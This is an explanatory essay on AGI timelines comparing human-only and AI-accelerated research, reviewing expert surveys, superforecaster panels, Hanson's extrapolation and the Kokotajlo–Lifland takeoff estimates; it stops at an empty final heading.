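# Would AGI take about a century of human-led research, and how much sooner would AI-driven research reach it?

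## The two routes and the terms used to compare them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means artificial intelligence that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work, the kind people do with their minds and, these days, computers. Some forecasts put AGI about a century away, and others a few years away. Much of the difference depends on who does the remaining research. People have done almost all AI research so far, and if they continued alone, the wait might be long. AI systems have begun to do some of the research, and if their share keeps growing, the wait might be short. How long would each route take, and how much sooner would the AI-driven one reach AGI?

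Forecasts of "a century" and "a few years" are often answers to different questions. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 774 AI researchers in October 2023 when machines would be able to do every human occupation, including surgery and truck driving. Their pooled forecast was a 50% chance by 2116. Other researchers in the same survey, who were asked about tasks instead of occupations, gave 2047. The short forecasts mostly concern something narrower. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect an AI that can replace a company's AI researchers to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows the work down. The 2116 and 2027 forecasts are compatible, though few people believe both.

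Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, a newsletter review of these forecasts, makes the same complaint: "Different people are talking about different things." He distinguishes the time until a system with some ability exists, the time until it changes the physical world, and the time until humans can no longer alter the outcome. The milestones below all concern ability. Grace and colleagues told their respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption.

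### The milestones

Six milestones recur in the forecasts. They run here roughly from easier to harder.

| Milestone | What counts as reaching it | A task it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | An AI does the job of the best human AI researcher, faster and in many copies | Pick the few experiments, out of dozens, that deserve next week's computing time, as well as the best scientist in the company would |
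| AGI | AI matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work | Prepare a firm's annual accounts and answer the auditor's queries |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | An AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Write a better brief in a hard tax case than leading tax lawyers can |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Install the wiring in a house |
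| Full automation of labour | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | Do the whole job of a surgeon |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | An AI is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task | Solve within a year a problem that would take tens of thousands of experts ten years |

Parts of this order are debatable. HLMI and full automation of labour include manual work, so they need capable and cheap robots as well as clever software, and an ASI confined to computers might come before either. HLMI and full automation of labour are also nearly the same event. Grace and colleagues point out that an occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, or close to it. Their respondents nevertheless put the two about 70 years apart.

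SAR and AGI are hard to rank for a different reason: SAR requires deep ability in a narrow area, while AGI requires broad but shallower ability. An AI might do better research than the best scientist at a leading company and still be very bad at interpreting a cluttered photograph. TED-AI covers AI research along with everything else, so a TED-AI could do a SAR's work if cost were no object. The AI-driven route to AGI depends on this ordering, because AI that became useful for research only when it became useful for everything could not bring AGI sooner.

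Forecasts also define their terms differently, which affects the dates they give. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines a SAR as working 30 times faster than the best human researcher, in 30 times as many copies as the company has researchers. The *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025), published by the same group eight months later, drops both multipliers and requires a SAR only to match what the company would achieve with human researchers alone if all of them were as good as its best. Lifland and colleagues give the plainest definition, that a company has a SAR when it would rather fire all its human researchers and keep the AIs than employ the best human researchers in the world with no AI. An early SAR forecast and a late one may therefore refer to systems that are not equally hard to build.

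"AGI" is an even looser term. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses it for a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, uses it for a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than humans, which is a much higher bar. The AI Futures Project has mostly stopped using the term, except to refer loosely to the whole set of milestones.

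TED-AI has a more precise test than the others. If it were placed in the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, it would have to be able to automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States. It need not do them all at once, but it must be able to do any tenth of them using half of the country's AI computing power. For ASI, Genewein and colleagues use a hypothetical comparison group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. They specify 2010 because a large enough group with modern tools could build an ASI first and give it the problem.

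### What AI research consists of

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of making AI systems more capable, and at the leading companies it runs as a loop. Someone has an idea, such as a change to a model's design or a new way of generating practice problems, and someone writes the code to test it. The first experiment is tiny, to catch bugs using little computation. Ideas that survive go on to larger tests, and the best go into the next big training run, the long computation in which a new model acquires its abilities from data.

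In the typical month Kokotajlo and Lifland sketch, most of the company's computing power goes into the big training run already under way. Several teams share the remainder, and each does one small-scale run a week with miniature warm-up runs in between. While one team writes code, the chips run another team's experiments, so a team that suddenly codes much faster will have no idle chips to use.

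*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, divides AI research work by the two main job titles. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and decide who gets computing time. Research engineers write the code, monitor the runs, fix what breaks and build datasets. Real jobs overlap, and the report acknowledges that there is little data on what the work involves in practice. Kokotajlo and Lifland make nearly the same distinction, between selecting experiments and implementing them, and the AI Futures Project calls skill at selecting them "research taste".

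The loop uses researchers' labour, compute (computing power) and data. The same chips train the models, run them and test new ideas. Forecasters treat data the most crudely of the three inputs. The AI Futures Project assumes in its model that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms, and Lifland guesses that modelling data properly would make the forecast dates a little later.

This spending produces two kinds of improvement. Compute growth means more and better chips. Software progress means better algorithms, data and training methods, which get more capability from the same chips. According to 80,000 Hours, the compute used to train leading models has grown about fourfold a year, and software progress makes each unit of it about three times as effective every year. Effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from software, therefore rises about twelvefold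 a year.

Genewein and colleagues reach nearly the same figure by a different method. They estimate that each year chip performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5, spending on chips by 2.5 and algorithmic efficiency by 3. Multiplied together, these give 11.25, which they round down to ten. The algorithmic factor is the least certain. They also cite an estimate of six for modern models, and Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay in Dean Ball's newsletter, repeats a figure of about four from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for what human-driven research achieves at a single company. Genewein and colleagues think tenfold annual growth in effective compute might produce linear gains in capability, exponential gains, or something in between.

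Much of the argument about speed depends on the distinction between chips and software. Researchers can use a better algorithm in the next training run almost at once, but they have to wait for factories to make a better chip. If AI does speed up its own development sharply, Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the effect to show first in software.

### Human-only research time and calendar time

Human-only research time is how long a stretch of AI progress would take if no AI helped with the research. Calendar time is how long the stretch actually takes, with whatever help AI gives. Human-only research time measures the size of the stretch, so it stays the same no matter how much AI speeds up the work, just as a trail sign that puts a village six hours' walk away is still correct for someone who takes the bus.

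Kokotajlo and Lifland define human-only time with a thought experiment. Humanity has reached a milestone and must reach the next one without using the AI it has just built to speed up the research. The number of researchers and the amount of hardware stay fixed, and no training run may use more compute than the one that produced the current system. Progress slows as researchers use up the easy ideas. The human-only time is the number of years they take to reach the next milestone.

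This rule is stricter than most people assume when they picture humans doing the research, because compute and staff have both grown fast. A looser version lets both keep growing and gives a shorter time for the same progress. Any estimate for the human-led route therefore depends on which version the forecaster chose.

Forecasters convert human-only time to calendar time with a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster software progress goes with AI help than without it. Kokotajlo and Lifland define it as the number of weeks of work without any post-2024 AI that would equal one week with it. If the multiplier stays at five, ten human-only years take two calendar years.

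The multiplier differs from labour uplift, which is how many times faster researchers would have to think and work without AI to match what they do with it. Uplift is normally the larger number because faster researchers still have to wait for experiments to finish. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, the median estimate was that their output was about four times what it would have been without AI. Lifland and colleagues, working from an outside evaluation of Anthropic, estimated that AI made the company's overall progress in November about 1.7 times as fast.

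The human-only route is hard to time because nobody takes it any more. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share of the code merged into the company's codebase at more than 80% as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that Google's chief executive put the AI-generated share of the company's new code at 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reported in September that, by Anthropic's own count, Claude led 26% of the company's R&D and collaborated with staff on about 90% of their work.

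AI that writes most of the code is well short of doing most of the research, and people at Anthropic still choose the goals. Even so, the human-led route is now a counterfactual. A controlled trial can take AI away from a few programmers for a few weeks, but no leading company will give it up for a decade to measure how long research takes without it. Forecasters can instead estimate the length of the human-led route from the years when people led every step, or by asking staff to imagine their work without AI. But the record from those years is getting older, and Anthropic suspects that its staff overstated how much AI helped them.

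### The argument in four premises

The case that AI-driven research would reach AGI much sooner than human-led research rests on four premises.

1. A certain amount of human-only research time separates us from AGI.
2. AI short of AGI can do that research.
3. More research labour speeds progress up, despite limited compute.
4. The speedup lasts or grows as ideas get harder to find.

Saying that some amount of research separates us from AGI assumes that research is what is missing. If the obstacle were electricity or chip factories, better software would help only to the extent that it could substitute for them. The time this research would take also depends on how fast humans would do it. 80,000 Hours argues that investment and the research workforce cannot keep growing at current rates much beyond 2030, so work that seems ten years away at today's pace could take humans considerably longer.

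Whether AI short of AGI can do the research depends largely on research taste. Anthropic thinks progress rarely comes from flashes of insight and mostly comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, which Claude is already good at. Others think the choice of problem matters most, and Anthropic admits that Claude is still well behind people there. Ball's essay predicts that much of this work will soon be automated, because a great deal of it amounts to software engineering. That is a reasonable description of the engineers' half of the work, but it is much less certain that it fits the scientists' half.

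Limited compute is the most mundane obstacle. A million AI researchers who share one company's chips must wait their turn to use them, and an experiment that needs a week of computation still takes a week. Even so, more researchers can help by choosing better experiments and wasting less compute, but how much they help is an empirical question.

The more research AGI requires, the more it matters whether the speedup from AI keeps growing. If AGI were five years of human-only research away, a steady twofold speedup would bring it in two and a half years, and further growth in the speedup would matter little. If it were a hundred such years away, the same speedup would still leave a fifty-year wait, and reaching AGI in five years would take an average speedup of twenty times. So anyone who thinks AGI would take human researchers many decades, but still expects it within a few years, needs the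 speedup to grow a great deal.

Toner and colleagues found no consensus on this question among the experts at their workshop. Sceptics point to diminishing returns, which Ball compares to a car that needs more energy for each extra mile per hour. Optimists answer that the field still has many easy gains in efficiency left. Genewein and colleagues describe two competing exponential trends, AI's growing contribution to research and the research's growing difficulty. Small differences between the two growth rates decide the outcome in the long run, but they are hard to measure early on.

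## What surveys of experts say, and where the figure of a century comes from

The best-known source for "about a century" is one question in a survey of AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads. AI Impacts has run much the same survey four times since 2016, and the 2023 round produced the date of 2116 for full automation of labour, then 93 years away.

For that round the team looked up the people who had published in 2022 at six leading venues for AI research and emailed about 20,000 of them. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 18,459 of the addresses worked and 2,778 people replied, a response rate of 15%. The team offered them $50 each. Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" so that people worried about AI risk would have no special reason to reply.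 Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were still only 84% as likely to reply as the average, and they expected HLMI about eleven years sooner than everyone else, so a perfectly representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

Each person saw only a random part of the questionnaire, so 1,714 people gave forecasts for HLMI and 774 for full automation of labour. Half of them named the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of the milestone. The other half gave the probability of reaching it within set periods, usually 10 years, 20 years, and either 40 or 50 years. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%.

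Averaging this way gives a lot of influence to people who expect a very long wait. If four in ten respondents think a milestone is many centuries off, the average curve can reach 50% only at a date by which the other six in ten are, on average, 83% sure it will have happened. So 2116 is not the date a typical respondent had in mind.

The dates have also moved a good deal between rounds.

| Round | Respondents | HLMI, 50% chance | Full automation of labour, 50% chance | Years from the round to full automation |
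|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 120 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 142 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 93 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 74 |

Two of these figures differ slightly from the ones the team first published, because of small later corrections to the data and the code. The original paper on the 2016 round, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), put full automation of labour 122 years away, and AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) gave 2059 for HLMI.

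AI Impacts ran the newest round in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026) points out that the answers were more than 18 months old by then. The team also suspects that the sample has too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at the venues it draws on. Even so, these researchers no longer put full automation of labour a century away. Their date of 2098 is 72 years from December 2026.

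### Two nearly identical questions, 69 years apart

In every round of the survey, researchers have put full automation of labour at least 56 years after HLMI. Yet HLMI is arguably the harder milestone, since it covers tasks that nobody does for a living. Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, called "every task" a very high bar, especially when machines must be both better and cheaper. If so, full automation should come first or at about the same time.

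Differences between the respondents cannot easily explain the gap, because the questions were assigned at random. The gap probably comes from differences between the questions themselves. Grace and colleagues say they do not know which of these differences matters, but they list several candidates.

The order of the questions may be one reason that respondents gave later dates for automating all jobs than for automating every task. Before dating full automation of labour, they had to date the automation of four particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then name an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about which job will be hardest to automate is likely to give a later date for all jobs than someone who is asked about "every task" without those earlier questions.

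Respondents may also have interpreted the questions differently. Grace and colleagues suggest that people may picture physical work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks. That would explain part of the gap, but it does not fit well with the answers about which job would be automated last. The most common answers were computing and mathematical jobs (91 respondents), jobs in the sciences (77) and healthcare (56), so few of these respondents seem to have had physical work in mind. Some respondents may also have answered as if the question were about when firms would actually replace their staff, although the instructions were to think about feasibility.

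The remaining possible explanation is that only the HLMI group was told to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Respondents who dated full automation of labour could allow for wars, pandemics or a ban on AI. This surely pushed some dates back, but respondents would have had to think severe disruption very likely for it to explain most of a 69-year gap.

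Whether the survey set the years or the probabilities also had a large effect. For HLMI, people who were given probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance at 17 years, while people who were given years and asked for probabilities put it at 34. The team weighted the two formats equally for both milestones, so this effect does not explain why the milestones came out so far apart. The choice of format does weaken the 2116 date, though, because half of the 774 respondents gave no probability for any year later than about 2073. Their forecasts between 2073 and 2116 come entirely from the shape of the curve that the team fitted to their answers, and two curves that agree closely up to 2073 can reach 50% decades apart. Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement.

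The forecasts for the two questions were much closer at the early end, where respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and full automation of labour a 10% chance by 2037. They differ mostly about the distant future, where they are also least stable. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, while the dates for the 32 tasks included in both moved only one year earlier on average.

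The 2116 date is therefore a weak basis for the claim that AGI is a century away. Experts did give that date, but researchers drawn at random from the same pool gave 2047 for something at least as hard. In the AI Impacts document, Grace advises treating the survey's dates as rough estimates and sees little reason to think them highly reliable.

Full automation of labour includes manual work as well, so even if a forecast like 2116 were exactly right, it would give only the latest date by which AGI would arrive.

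### What respondents assumed about help from AI

Nothing in the questionnaire supports reading 2116 as the date when humans would achieve full automation of labour without AI's help. The question about full automation included no assumption about research. The HLMI question asked people to assume that human science would not suffer a major setback, but not that humans would work without AI, so a respondent who expected AI to write most research code by 2030 could take that into account.

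The respondents had also just estimated when machines would be able to do an AI researcher's job. Suppose one of them answered 2050 for that job and 2110 for the last occupation. Machines could then be doing AI research for the sixty years in between, and nobody told the respondent to ignore that possibility.

So 2116 is a forecast of calendar time that includes whatever amount of AI help each respondent imagined. Research by humans alone could take longer, but we can't estimate how much longer from the survey.

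Respondents answered three questions relevant to whether they expected AI to speed up progress, with about 300 replies to each. All three concern what happens after HLMI, so they do not show how much help respondents expected from AI in reaching it.

One group of respondents read an argument that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. According to AI Impacts, 29% thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 24% gave it about an even chance, and 47% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. A second group gave a median 20% chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically, for instance tenfold, within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and an 80% chance within thirty years.

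The remaining group's median estimates of the chance that machines would become vastly better than humans at all professions were 10% within two years of HLMI and 60% within thirty. If HLMI arrived in 2047, that would mean a 60% chance by 2077, which is 39 years before 2116, the date by which their colleagues gave machines an even chance of being able to do every job. The medians have hardly changed since 2016, although AI has changed enormously, and it seems unlikely that many respondents checked their answers against one another.

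In the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues also asked people to imagine that the past decade had had only half as much of some input to AI progress, and to estimate how much progress would have been lost. Respondents thought that halving the fall in the cost of computing would have hurt the most, and that halving researchers' effort or progress in algorithms would have hurt the least. Taken at face value, this counts against the argument that large numbers of AI systems doing research would speed up progress, since they would add labour. But losing half of the researchers is a very different change from gaining a hundred times as many. An unusual number of people also answered exactly 0% or exactly 100%, so the team suspected that some had misunderstood the question.

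### Hanson's extrapolation

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, estimated a much longer wait by asking about past progress instead of asking for a date. Around 2012 he asked experienced AI researchers how much of the distance to human-level ability their own subfields had covered in the previous twenty years. The usual answer was about 5 to 10%. Hanson then assumed that progress would continue at the same pace.

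A subfield that covers 10% of the distance in 20 years would need 200 years to cover all of it at the same rate, and one that covers 5% would need 400. These totals are the source of "two to four centuries", but they include the 20 years researchers had already spent covering the first 5 or 10%, so the remaining wait was 180 to 380 years.

The method has a good deal going for it. Researchers know the recent history of their own field better than they know the future, and nobody has to guess what an AI of 2090 will be like. It also says something about the human-led route that the 2116 date cannot, because people did practically all of the research in the two decades that Hanson's experts were looking back on. Staff and computing power grew in those years, however, so the figure belongs to the looser kind of human-led estimate, in which both keep growing. (The 95-year figure in *AI 2027*,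 the scenario that Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast supports, also concerns human-only research, but it comes from a thought experiment about a different stretch of progress.)

This method's weaknesses are the estimated shares and the pace. Nobody can measure the distance to human-level ability, and small differences in the estimated share matter: an estimate of 10% instead of 5% roughly halves the projected wait.

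The assumption of a constant pace is worse, because most researchers report that the pace has been rising. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked people whether their area had progressed faster in the first or the second half of their time in it. Of those asked, 60% said the second half and 17% said the first. The split was 56% to 18% in 2022 and 67% to 10% in 2016.

Even a modest acceleration would greatly shorten Hanson's estimate of centuries. Suppose, for illustration, that the pace of progress rises by 5% a year. The remaining 90% of the distance, which would take 180 years at a constant half a percentage point a year, then takes about 47. The slower subfield, with 95% still to go, needs about 61 years instead of 380. Doubling the starting speed would halve the time at a constant pace, but with this acceleration it saves at most about 14 years. Once progress accelerates, the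 experts' guess about the share already covered matters much less than how fast the pace grows, which Hanson's experts were not asked to forecast.

Grace and colleagues also asked their own respondents a version of Hanson's question, which was what fraction of the progress to human level their areas had made since they started working there. Like Hanson, they extrapolated from the answers on the questionable assumption that progress would continue at a constant pace. The median result was a wait of 19 years, at most a ninth as long as Hanson's.

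The most likely reason is that the two groups were looking back on different periods. Hanson's experts were describing roughly the 1990s and 2000s. Grace's respondents had spent a median of five years in their areas, so most of them were describing the years just before 2023, when AI was advancing quickly. A researcher who thinks the last five years covered a fifth of the distance will conclude that twenty more are enough.

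Both groups extrapolated from the rate of progress they had seen, so their estimates are reliable only if progress in those years was typical. The method also measures each subfield separately. AGI requires human-level ability in every necessary subfield, so progress in areas such as translation or image recognition is not enough until the slowest one catches up, and a median across subfields doesn't show how long that will take.

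### Superforecasters and the expert panel

AI researchers are experts on AI but, as far as anyone knows, have no special skill at forecasting. Superforecasters are not AI experts, but the company Good Judgment Inc. has picked them out for their accuracy in past forecasting contests, and research on geopolitical questions found that their accuracy lasted for several years. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to forecast better, ran a tournament in which the superforecasters' median date for AGI was 2081, almost six decades away. For a while this was the most sceptical respectable estimate available.

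Since June 2025 the institute has run a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, of superforecasters, AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. In the first three waves, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote over 460,000 words explaining their answers, so these forecasts are more considered than most.

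The Forecasting Research Institute asked about AGI in the eighth wave of its survey, between April 20 and May 11, 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median of 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts. The superforecasters' median was 34 years earlier than in the survey about four years before, but the two surveys used different tests for AGI, so some of the change may come from the wording.

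These medians carry a condition that is easy to miss. Panelists first gave the chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 at all, and the median answer in both groups was 80%. They then gave a date on the assumption that it would. For the experts, that second forecast put a 25% chance on 2039 or earlier, 50% on 2050 and 75% on 2065. Allowing for the one-in-five chance that AGI does not arrive this century moves the date at which the experts would give it even odds to roughly 2058. (This combines the medians of separate answers, so it is only approximate.)

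The panel's definition of AGI also pushes its forecast dates later. The system has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It has to be on sale, and running it can cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. More than half of the panelists must then agree that such a system exists. That could take a long time, so they may spend some of the years before 2050 arguing about a system that has already arrived.

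Even so, it is odd that the panel gave a later date than the older survey. The researchers whom AI Impacts questioned in 2024 put HLMI, which includes physical work such as wiring houses, at 2042. The panel answered more than a year later, after much more progress, and its milestone leaves out physical work. It includes economists and policy researchers as well as people who publish at AI conferences, which may explain some of the difference.

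Other groups expect AGI much sooner. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, nearly 2,000 forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus averaged a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033, as of February 2026. Metaculus uses yet another definition of AGI. In October 2026, Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news report, 22% said AGI already exists, another 24% expected it within two years, and another 19% within three to five.

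The sample is small and is weak evidence about the field as a whole. About two thirds of the respondents thought that AGI existed or would arrive within five years, and 52% thought that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must have held both views. These respondents evidently do not think that needing a breakthrough means a long wait, and some of them may expect AI to help make the breakthrough.

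The panel answered in the spring, before the alarm of November 2026. That month, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), forecasters who had thought their worst fears were about a decade away came to expect them within the next few years.

### Dates that AI has already overtaken

Some of the forecasts in these surveys have already been tested, most clearly in mathematics. In 2023 the researchers expected AI to take 22 years, until 2045, to prove theorems worth publishing in top mathematics journals. They expected it to take 27 years, until 2050, to solve a long-standing open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar reward.

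A proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems, in November 2026, three years after the survey and 24 years ahead of the forecast. Two months earlier, 25 Fields Medal winners had accepted that AI can now solve major problems, in a declaration that otherwise attacked the AI companies for treating such problems as a benchmark.

The forecast looks strange even without hindsight, because researchers in the same survey expected machines to do every task better than people by 2047, three years before they expected a machine to solve a problem of this kind.

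The panel's forecasts of programming ability went out of date even faster. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, measures this ability by the length of the software tasks a model can complete, counted in the hours a human expert would need. When the eighth wave opened on April 20, 2026, the best model could complete tasks of about an hour and a half with an 80% success rate. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours, and the superforecasters' was 3.5. On May 8, less than three weeks later and with the survey still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which managed 3 hours and 6 minutes, close to the level forecast for the end of the year.

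The experts had forecast that AI would be able to do tasks of eight hours or more in 2030, and the superforecasters had forecast 2028. As of December 2026, the leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or longer, though less than 80% of the time. The experts' forecast of 2030 now looks too late.

Other forecasts are still untested. The 2023 respondents expected machines to be able to wire a new house by about 2040, and no machine has done so yet. They expected machines to write a high-quality machine learning paper by 2042, which is the forecast that matters most to the AI-driven route. That date is hard to reconcile with one company's report that an AI already leads a quarter of its research and development.

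Respondents have made mistakes in both directions. Grace and colleagues found that researchers in the later surveys put 15 of the 18 tasks from the 2016 survey further off. The errors that AI has exposed since 2023 are mostly in mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers. Automating the work of surgeons and electricians may still take as long as respondents thought, which would delay full automation of labour even if AGI came early.

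## How long research would take with humans alone and no more compute

Surveys give calendar dates that depend on both human research and an unknown amount of help from AI. The most explicit estimate of how long people would need on their own is in the takeoff forecast that Kokotajlo and Lifland published in April 2025 alongside *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from superb programming to superintelligence in about a year. The forecast's 95-year figure is easy to mistake for the time needed to reach AGI.

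The thought experiment fixes the number of researchers, the supply of chips and the size of training runs. The researchers may run experiments on the AI they have just built or use it to generate training data, but the AI may not propose, choose or code experiments.

Kokotajlo and Lifland started from a superhuman coder, an AI that does the coding in AI research as well as an AI company's best engineer but 30 times faster, and that can run as 30 times as many copies as the company has researchers. They assumed that one would exist in March 2027 and estimated how long three stretches of research from that point would take.

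| Stretch | Median human-only time | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to SAR | 4 years, with a separate 15% chance of zero | 1.5 to 10 years |
| SAR to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 2.3 to 380 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to ASI | 95 years | 2.4 to 1,000,000 years |

An 80% range leaves a 10% chance that the true value is below it and a 10% chance that it is above it. On a logarithmic scale, a superintelligent AI researcher is twice as far above the company's best researcher as that person is above the median researcher. For example, if the best researcher's work is worth three times the median researcher's, the AI's work is worth nine times the best researcher's.

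### From coder to researcher: about four years

The estimate for the shortest stage has the most concrete reasoning behind it. A superhuman coder can build and run any experiment but may be poor at deciding which ones to run. Kokotajlo and Lifland listed the reasons it might fall short and guessed how long humans would take to fix each.

They gave a 15% chance that nothing would need fixing. People have often guessed wrong about which skills will be hard for machines, and a great scientist may differ from a great engineer mainly in knowledge.

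They gave a 25% chance that the AI would only need better practice, such as exercises in replicating a paper or predicting an experiment's result before it runs. Humans could build and test these exercises in about two years, if the training took no more computation than the coder's did. They gave a further 30% chance that the training would take much more computation, for instance because whole teams of AIs had to practise on long projects. Nobody can buy extra chips in the thought experiment, so researchers would first have to make training more efficient, which might take five years.

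The remaining 30% went to cases that need new science. A program can check whether code passes its tests, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a piece of research matters, and teaching research may require methods that don't exist yet. Kokotajlo and Lifland again guessed about five years, with a range of 2 to 15. They thought such barriers take years to overcome, "but not decades", and pointed to game-playing AI, which in about a decade went from AlphaGo to EfficientZero, a system that learns from far less experience. That comparison is too favorable to the human-only route, because researchers' compute grew rapidly throughout that decade and would not grow here.

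Combining the cases gives a median of 4 years if the coder is not already a SAR, or about 3.4 years after including the 15% chance that it is. The upper end is less reliable because Kokotajlo and Lifland put the 90th percentile at 10 years in their summary but at 20 in a later passage.

### Nineteen years, and how diminishing returns produce them

Nobody can list what an AI would have to learn to be far better at research than any human, so for the next stretch Kokotajlo and Lifland used a rule of diminishing returns. It resembles one in a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI might take off. Each doubling of total research effort so far multiplies the value of the AI's research work by the same factor. Going from 10 to 20 years of total effort therefore improves the AI's research as much as going from 20 to 40, so each equal gain takes more effort than the last.

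The rule needs a starting total and the size of one step. They estimated that when AI first matches the company's median researcher, the field will have done the equivalent of about ten years of work at its 2025 pace. They guessed that humans would take five more years to get from there to a SAR, which would bring the total to 15 years, or 1.5 times the starting total.

By definition, the jump from a SAR to a superintelligent AI researcher is twice as large as the jump from the median researcher to a SAR. Total effort therefore has to grow by a factor of 1.5 twice, from 15 years to 22.5 and then to 33.75. Subtracting the 15 years already spent leaves 18.75 years, or about 19.

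In symbols, if humans need *A* years to get from the median researcher to a SAR, total effort at the SAR is *S* = 10 + *A*, and the next stretch takes *S* × (*S*/10)² − *S* years. The result depends heavily on *A*:

| Years from median researcher to SAR (*A*) | Years from SAR to superintelligent AI researcher |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 19 |
| 10 | 60 |
| 25 | 394 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range for *A* was 1 to 25 years, and putting those two values into the formula gives almost exactly their published range of 2.3 to 380. The published range is so wide because of uncertainty about one input, their five-year guess for *A*.

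The weak part of that guess is the addition of up to 3 years, for the time between the median researcher and the coder, to the 4 years between coder and SAR. They derived it from up to 3 calendar months of work at five times human speed, which is only about 15 months of human work. Without the addition, *A* is 4 and the stretch falls from 19 years to 13. The starting total matters less. With *A* at 5, a total of 5 years would make the stretch 30 years, and a total of 20 would make it 14.

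The figures also imply a value for the returns to research (r). Kokotajlo and Lifland measured r by how often the progress multiplier doubles, and got about 4. Davidson, who works mainly from measured gains in efficiency, put it at 2 in 2022 and later at 1.2. Kokotajlo and Lifland think efficiency data miss much of the value of new abilities, which is reasonable but hard to quantify. The disagreement matters a great deal here, because with r at 1.2 the same formula would put the superintelligent AI researcher more than 500 years of human-only research beyond a SAR.

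In the one outside check, three professional forecasters from FutureSearch estimated that the same stretch would take 11.5 years, with a range of 1.75 to 27, assuming a SAR in 2027. Their middle estimate is not far from 19 years, but they thought a wait of centuries was much less likely.

### The 95 years lead to superintelligence

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the last stretch, from superintelligent AI researcher to ASI, by comparing it with the jump from superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to superintelligent AI researcher. A superintelligent AI researcher already far exceeds the best human in AI research, and an ASI has to do so in every field. They guessed that a bit less than one such jump would account for comparing the AI with a whole profession instead of one company's staff, and that another half a jump would extend its ability from AI research to all other cognitive work.

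That made about 1.25 jumps. They raised it to 1.5, with a range of 0.3 to 7.5, to allow for changing returns to research. (The text says they expect r to be "increasing", which would argue for fewer jumps. Elsewhere they expect it to fall.)

One jump multiplied total effort by 2.25, so one and a half jumps multiply it by about 3.4, from 34 years to 114, which adds 80 years. Without the increase from 1.25 jumps to 1.5, it would have added about 59. Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation, which also varies the inputs, gives a median of 95 years.

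The upper end of a million years comes from compounding a long last stretch with slower earlier progress. If the last stretch took 7.5 jumps and everything else went as expected, humans would need nearly 15,000 years, and slower earlier progress would make it much longer. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought their upper end was probably too high, though they found it conceivable that progress on a fixed stock of chips would become extremely slow before reaching ASI.

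### Where AGI falls

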